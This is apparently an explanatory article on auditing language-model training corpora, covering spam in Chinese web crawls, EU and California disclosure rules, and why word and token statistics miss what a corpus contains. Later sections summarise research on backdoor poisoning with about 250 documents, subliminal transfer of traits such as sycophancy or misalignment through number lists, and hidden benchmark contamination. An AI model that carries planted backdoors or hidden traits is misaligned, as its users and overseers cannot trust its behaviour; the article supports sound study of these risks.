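| Year | All polluted | Adult | Gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 35.35 | 24.73 | 5.31 |
| 2022 | 61.87 | 54.53 | 1.05 |
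| 2023 | 62.90 | 55.86 | 0.54 |
| 2024 | 34.83 | 28.01 | 1.48 |
| 2025 | 38.01 | 30.53 | 0.74 |
| 2026 | 79.52 | 68.72 | 0.21 |

Gambling terms have become much rarer, which would fit China's campaign against cross-border gambling. The total has no clear trend. It nearly halved in 2024 and doubled in 2026, and one crawl a year isn't enough to tell a change in the Chinese web from a change in what the crawler collected.

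The method doesn't transfer to English. In vocabularies of 150,000 tokens, the researchers found 76,404 polluted tokens for Chinese and 413 for English. BPE doesn't merge across the spaces between English words, so a phrase like "online casino" can't become one token, and the low count isn't evidence that English web text is cleaner than Chinese web text.

### What the percentages are percentages of

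The 2026 paper's summary of one result, that 68.72 percent of the Chinese crawl is adult content, is misleading because the calculation leaves out every token with fewer than three Chinese characters.

Most Chinese words are shorter than three characters, so a tokenizer splits ordinary prose mainly into short tokens. Spam pages repeat the same long phrases thousands of times, and BPE turns those phrases into single long tokens. Suppose a corpus has a million Chinese tokens, of which 50,000 have at least three characters, and 40,000 of those are spam. These spam tokens make up 80 percent of the long tokens but 4 percent of all tokens. The share of long tokens that are spam is useful for comparing corpora audited in the same way, but a developer can't use it to determine how much text to delete.

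The choice of denominator may also explain why the two papers report different pollution rates for mC4's Chinese content: 2 to 3 percent in the 2025 paper and 25.41 percent in the 2026 paper. The 2025 paper's formula divides by "Chinese tokens", without a minimum length. If that means all Chinese tokens, both figures could be correct, provided that long tokens make up roughly a tenth of the Chinese text, which is plausible.

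However, the later paper says it follows the earlier one in counting only tokens of three or more characters. If so, the denominators are the same and the roughly tenfold gap must have another cause. Several differences between the studies could explain it. The earlier study trained its tokenizer on English and Chinese together, which leaves less room in the vocabulary for Chinese spam phrases, while the later one used only Chinese. The earlier sample was random, while the later one was the first 14 percent of the Chinese files, where gambling pages may have been concentrated. The earlier direct count also relied on people to check each token. Calculating both percentages from one sample with one tokenizer would show how much of the gap the denominator explains.

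### What developers have to disclose

Inferring the composition of training corpora from tokenizers would matter less if developers published it. Two laws now require some disclosure, but neither requires developers to publish the composition.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) specifies what the summary must contain. For text, the provider selects one of three size ranges: under a billion tokens, one billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. A corpus of 2 billion tokens therefore falls in the same range as one of 9 trillion. The provider also describes the languages and types of content, names the large public datasets it used, and lists the top 10 percent of the web domains it scraped,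 ranked by amount of content. Smaller companies can list fewer domains.

The notice states that providers need not disclose the exact mix of sources, which the Commission treats as a possible trade secret. The template doesn't require word lengths, document lengths, token frequencies or any other lexical profile, though providers may add information voluntarily. If a tokenizer's merge list is published, an outsider may still be able to estimate language shares that the summary leaves out.

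The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 and sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

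California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data since January 2026. The current text, which the legal archive AGORA reproduces, requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets that covers twelve items, including the datasets' sources or owners, the number and types of data points, and whether the developer cleaned or modified the data. The list does not include a lexical profile or a breakdown by language. An earlier draft would have required a description of each dataset, and the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup notes that some developers may now claim that one collective summary is enough.

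Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged the law as a violation of free speech. *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that a federal judge refused to block it in March 2026. The company's appeal came before the Ninth Circuit on 18 November, and the court had not published a decision ten days later, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The law remains in force in the meantime.

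## How different corpora can share the same profile

Very different texts can have the same distributions of word length, document length and token frequency, as constructed examples prove. Even if the law required developers to publish these figures for their training corpora, outsiders could not work out from them what the corpora contain. In experiments, differences that would not show up in these figures have had large effects on models.

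### Shuffled words

"The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain the same words, so they have the same word lengths, document length and word frequencies. Any document also shares its profile with a shuffled copy of itself. The longest document in the toy corpus, "The cat sat on the mat and the dog sat by the door", has 13 words, including four copies of "the" and two of "sat". These words can be arranged in 13!/(4! × 2!), or about 130 million, different orders, which all have the same profile even though nearly all are nonsense.

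Shuffling the words within every document of FineWeb would leave these three profiles unchanged. Token frequencies would hardly change either, because most tokenizers split text into words before they split words into tokens. But a model trained on the shuffled text would learn to write incoherent text.

Measurements that depend on order would reveal the shuffling. Fewer lines would end in punctuation, and the long repeated sequences from website templates would disappear. Counting pairs of neighbouring words would also work, since "of the" would become much rarer. But pair counts, like word counts, can be the same for texts with different meanings. "This is the cat that chased the dog that bit the man" and "This is the dog that bit the cat that chased the man" contain the same eleven pairs of neighbouring words, but the dog bites the man in the first sentence and the cat chases him in the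 second.

Shuffled text can still be useful for training. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) trained models to fill in missing words in sentences whose word order they had shuffled. After further training on specific tasks, the models did well on many of them. Sinha and colleagues attribute this mostly to information about which words occur together, which shuffling within a sentence preserves.

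Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, replied that models trained on shuffled text retain some information about the original order, partly because long and short sentences tend to contain different words. They also found that many language tasks require word order, often so much that later training can't make up for its loss. Shuffling therefore harms models, even if the damage doesn't show on some benchmarks.

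### Randomly typed words

A corpus may follow Zipf's law, which describes how often people use words, and still be nonsense. In 1957 the psychologist George Miller argued that random typing would produce much the same curve.

Suppose a program picks characters at random from 26 letters and a space, all equally likely, but never types two spaces in a row. Each extra letter divides the frequency of any particular word by 27, because the program has to pick that letter from 27 characters. It also multiplies the number of possible words by 26, so the ranks of the longer words are about 26 times as high. A frequency that falls by a factor of 27 whenever the rank rises by a factor of 26 follows

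f(r) ≈ C / r^a, where a = ln 27 / ln 26 ≈ 1.01

Random typing on 26 letter keys and a space bar, all equally likely, produces word frequencies very close to Zipf's law with an exponent of 1. The words average 27 letters, so Gopher's filter would remove the text for exceeding its limit of 10 on mean word length. If the chance of a space after each letter is raised to 20 percent, the average falls to five letters and the exponent rises only to 1.07. This gibberish would pass both a filter on mean word length and a rough check of Zipf's law, but it would fail Gopher's requirement of at least two common English words.

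A full word-length histogram would also expose the randomly typed text. In that text, 20 percent of words have one letter, 16 percent have two and 12.8 percent have three, and the share keeps falling as words get longer. In Mendenhall's first sample from *Vanity Fair*, only 2.5 percent of the words have one letter, and three-letter words are the most common.

Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg (2010), in *Random Texts Do Not Exhibit the Real Zipf's Law-Like Rank Distribution*, argue that the rank curves of random and real texts also differ. The formula above relates the frequency of words of a given length to their typical rank. The actual curve for equally likely letters falls in steps, with 26 equally common one-letter words, then 676 equally common two-letter words, and so on. Earlier writers had mostly accepted the approximate agreement without comparing random texts directly with real ones.

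Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg made that comparison for ten English texts, from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* to *Ulysses*. For each text, they generated three kinds of random text with the same number of words. The first made all characters equally likely, the second matched the real text's frequency of spaces, and the third used unequal letter frequencies, in some cases copied from the real text. They then compared the number of distinct words and the average and spread of the ranks. In every comparison, the real text was more than 36 standard deviations from the random average. Most versions of the random text had more distinct words than the real text, presumably because writers reuse words more often than random typing repeats them.

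The experiments didn't cover every possible setting, so some version of random typing might fit better. Still, the results are a strong argument against the idea that Zipf's law in language is just what random typing produces. An auditor can also use vocabulary size at a fixed text length to distinguish random typing from English. This test can't detect shuffled English, because shuffling leaves the word counts unchanged.

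### Mixtures with the same average

Suppose one corpus consists of 1,000 news reports of 500 words each, and another consists of 500 forum comments of 100 words each and 500 essays of 900 words each. Both have a mean document length of 500 words and a total of 500,000 words. A histogram of document lengths distinguishes them, because the news corpus has one bar and the mixture has two. The "cultural" part of the German Commons is a real example of such a mixture, as it contains both single pages and whole books.

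A histogram is most helpful when the groups are far apart compared with the variation within each. If two groups of equal size have bell-shaped distributions with the same standard deviation, their mixture has two peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart. For example, if documents' mean word length averages 4.4 letters in one group and 5.0 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.4 in each, the averages are 0.6 apart. This is less than the required 0.8, so the histogram has a single peak. The histogram is slightly wider than a uniform corpus would produce (the standard deviation is 0.5 instead of 0.4), but an auditor would need to know how wide to expect a uniform corpus to be. Averages of 4.2 and 5.2 would produce two peaks.

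No histogram of document lengths can separate groups that have the same distribution of lengths, such as a set of court judgments and a set of medical papers that happen to be equally long. Separate histograms of two attributes can also hide how the attributes are related. Here are two corpora, each with 500 short and 500 long documents:

| Corpus | Mean word length in 100-word documents | Mean word length in 900-word documents | Average over documents | Average over all words |
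|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 letters | 5 letters | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| B | 5 letters | 4 letters | 4.5 | 4.1 |

Corpora A and B have the same histograms of document length and of mean word length per document. They differ only in the average word length over all words, because the long documents contain 90 percent of the words. An auditor can detect the difference by plotting document length against mean word length, or by comparing the average weighted by document with the average weighted by word.

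### Replacing a small share of the tokens

If someone replaces a share e of the tokens in a corpus, no token's share of the corpus can change by more than e. The proof takes two lines:

1. In a corpus of N tokens, eN tokens change, so the count of any one token can rise or fall by at most eN.
2. Dividing by N, its share can rise or fall by at most e.

The same argument applies to any group of tokens, so the total variation distance between the old and new token-frequency profiles is also at most e. It applies to document lengths too. If someone replaces one document in a million, the share of documents at or below any given length changes by at most 0.000001, so the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance can't exceed that. Two random samples of 100 million documents from the same source would differ by roughly 0.0001 by chance, about a hundred times as much.

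This limit applies to shares but not to averages. In a corpus of a million 500-word documents, replacing one document with a 28-million-word document would raise the mean length from 500 to about 528 words.

Counting a specific phrase can reveal a change that is too small to show in the whole profile. Suppose a rare phrase occurs 40 times in a corpus of 100 billion tokens, and someone adds 4,000 more occurrences by replacing other text. The phrase's frequency relative to all tokens rises by only 0.000004 percentage points, which no plot of the whole profile would show. But its count is now 101 times as high, and the log-likelihood statistic G² for a comparison with the original corpus is about 5,200, far above any usual threshold.

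A targeted count can therefore reveal what a summary misses, provided that the auditor knows which phrase to count or has a trustworthy earlier version of the corpus. Without a known phrase, the auditor would have to compare the counts of every phrase in both versions and sort through thousands of harmless increases, such as those in mentions of new drugs and politicians.

### Poisoned documents

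Whether a change that small matters depends on which aspect of the model it affects. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied a model's average ability to predict clean text. They describe a corrupted corpus as a mixture

(1 − e)P + eQ

where P is the distribution of clean text and Q that of corrupted text. If the training error varies smoothly and the clean model is at its minimum, a small e moves the model's parameters a distance proportional to e. The error near a minimum grows with the square of the distance, so the damage should be proportional to e². Reducing the corrupted share to a tenth would then reduce the damage to a hundredth.

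In the models that Halder and colleagues trained, the damage followed a power of e, but the exponent wasn't a whole number and changed with model size and length of training. They prove that data with many extreme values can produce such exponents in a simplified model, and hypothesize that the same happens in real language models. On this measure, at least, the damage depends on the share of corrupted text and shrinks as that share falls.

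Data poisoning is a targeted attack in which someone plants documents in training data to change a model's behaviour. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Earlier research had generally assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the corpus, which would make large models hard to attack. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share of the corpus.

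They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using more text for the larger models. At every size, 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor, while 100 did not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. By the small-share argument, replacing those documents in the largest corpus can't change any token's share by more than 0.00016 percentage points.

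The number of poisoned examples also largely determined the outcome in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. When that number was held fixed, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect.

These results cover only a few simple behaviours. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoors would survive a realistic course of safety training, and in one experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened them. Their largest corpus had 260 billion tokens, so we can only extrapolate that the same number of poisoned documents would be enough in a corpus of many trillions. But the experiments show that an unchanged profile is no evidence that a corpus is free of poisoned documents.

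### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that seems to have nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and *Nature* published their paper in 2026. Their basic experiment, which Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, has five steps:

1. Tell a model, the teacher, that it loves a certain animal, such as cats.
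2. Ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. Discard every answer that is badly formatted or contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same base model, the student, on the remaining lists.
5. Ask the student what its favourite animal is.

The student model often names cats, although its training data contained only numbers. In Cloud and colleagues' number experiments, the trait did not pass between models that started from different random parameters. Their explanation is that if two models start with the same parameters, training one to imitate any output of the other also moves its parameters towards the other's.

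*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the experiment and extended it to other traits. A student model fine-tuned on numbers from an ordinary Qwen model mentioned Donald Trump in about 0.06 percent of its answers to questions about politicians. The figure was 78 percent when the teacher model that produced the numbers had been told to love Trump. The effect was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. Fine-tuning also made Qwen less likely to name some of the animals.

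A classifier trained to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's lists from a control's had an AUC of only 0.53. This is close to a real case of two datasets with the same profile but different effects. However, the classifier judged one list at a time, and small differences in frequency can add up over 10,000 lists.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested whether number frequencies alone could transmit the trait. They replaced every number in a set of lists with a random draw that followed the teacher's number frequencies, so the order of the numbers carried no information. These lists still produced 40 to 92 percent of the original effect in small Pythia models and 5 to 36 percent in OLMo models. Earlier teams, working with larger chat models, had shuffled the teachers' numbers across all answers, which kept the frequencies the same but removed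 most of the effect.

The signal therefore seems to lie partly in the frequency profile for some models and mainly in the order of the numbers for others. A sensitive comparison of frequencies might reveal something odd in the Pythia data, but it wouldn't identify the trait. A frequency profile can't show a signal that lies in the order of the numbers.

Tang and colleagues also found some transfer between models that didn't share a starting point, though it was usually much weaker. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97 percent of students showed a stronger preference for the animal than every control student. When the models differed in both their initial parameters and the order of their training data, 19 percent did. Among the students that exceeded every control, the median increase in the probability of naming the animal was 35 percentage points when the models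 were the same and 0.8 points when they differed.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on instead of all the model's parameters, and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions before a conversation. One student model mentioned wolves in 98 percent of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in fine-tuning, but in only 13 percent when the prompt was empty. Tang and colleagues did get the effect while training all the parameters of a small Pythia model, so LoRA isn't strictly necessary. The effect is still hard to predict because it depends on the model and the prompt.

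Two other papers extend the finding beyond lists of numbers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports the effect in eight new fine-tuning tasks and presents a method for identifying and preventing it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes 25,000 pairs of answers selected from an existing dataset of 740,000. Training on these pairs made several different student models more sycophantic or misaligned than training on a random selection did. The researchers' auditing method detected the traits even though the pairs themselves were ordinary.

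*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows that training a model on a suspicious batch of data can fail to reveal such problems. The researchers used 5,000 lists of numbers from a teacher model instructed to answer in German. A student trained on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 ordinary lists, which reduced the German-speaking teacher's lists to under 5 percent of the data. With this mixture, the student answered in German 72 percent of the time when the prompt contained a certain name, and never in the control tests.

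They propose that the clean lists provide a contrast, without which the training data doesn't show whether the trait goes with the name or with the task of continuing numbers. Training for just as long on the 5,000 lists alone had no effect, so the extra training steps didn't account for the result.

These experiments all used fine-tuning data, usually thousands of examples from a single source. They don't show that a trait could spread the same way through a pretraining corpus of trillions of tokens from millions of sources.

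### Reworded and translated test questions

A targeted count works only if the auditor searches for the right string. An exact-match search can miss a reworded or translated test question, which can be just as useful to a model as the original.

Some developers now also search by meaning. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a check of post-training data, used in the later stages of training, against 30 benchmarks. Two measures of similarity produced a shortlist of possible matches, and a language model then judged each one. The developers removed 20,671 examples, about 0.09 percent of the data, which matched 6 percent of the benchmark questions.

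*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* reports a larger search of the Olmo 3 training data, covering all the post-training data and 1 percent of the pretraining data. The researchers converted texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and had a language model judge the closest matches. They found at least one equivalent for every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, and for 76 percent of the problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. Standard methods of removing test questions would have caught few of the matching pairs:

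| Method | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared sequence of 13 words (GPT-3) | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Shared string of 50 characters (GPT-4) | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| Olmo 3's own procedure | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| All tested methods combined | 10.9% | 0.6% |

The definition of an equivalent was broad enough to include training examples that posed a more general task or supplied the idea needed for the test problem. One MBPP problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list. This is a common exercise, so a match doesn't imply that anyone copied the benchmark.

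The researchers then tested the effect on scores using MuSR, a reasoning benchmark with no equivalents in the data they had searched. They fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples, 500 of which were reworded versions of half the MuSR questions. By the end of training, these models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than models trained on clean data. Fine-tuning on texts that were only similar to the questions did not produce this gain. For Olmo, though, part of the gap came from a fall in the clean model's score during training. Each question in the reworded half had four copies per 10,000 examples, in line with the rate estimated for MBPP, but together the copies made up 5 percent of the data. The 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used when training models from scratch were a far smaller share of the training data.

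Translation can also hide test questions in training data. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) fine-tuned four models on English training questions and varying amounts of Arabic translations of the MMLU test. With all the translations included, accuracy on the English test rose from 57.7 to 69.0 percent for Mistral and from 33.2 to 43.1 percent for Llama, with smaller gains for Gemma and Qwen. Two methods of checking for memorised English text mostly failed to detect the exposure.

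The experiment didn't include models trained on Arabic questions from outside the test, so some of the gain could come from extra practice at multiple-choice questions. This seems especially likely for Gemma, whose score rose from 22.0 to 28.4 percent on a test where guessing gives 25. On a reading-comprehension benchmark the results were mixed, and Mistral's score collapsed at the highest exposure. That benchmark gives models the relevant passage, so having seen the questions before helps less.

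Older experiments support the same conclusion. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) reports that vision-language models scored higher after training on reworded questions. The researchers generated three paraphrases of each question and used the one that shared the fewest five-word sequences with the original. *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) reports that training on translated test questions raised MMLU scores by 5 to 10 percent, with larger effects for European languages than for Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Braun credits Yang and colleagues with showing in 2023 that paraphrased questions could raise scores while going undetected by a search for shared word sequences.

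*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares 47 public models on original and paraphrased questions, using a method calibrated on 74 models with known contamination. Contamination raised most models' scores by similar amounts and rarely changed their ranking. However, a model trained on paraphrases might do well on both versions, which would make its contamination harder to detect this way. Even if the ranking is right, inflated scores would still overstate how well a model can solve a particular kind of problem.
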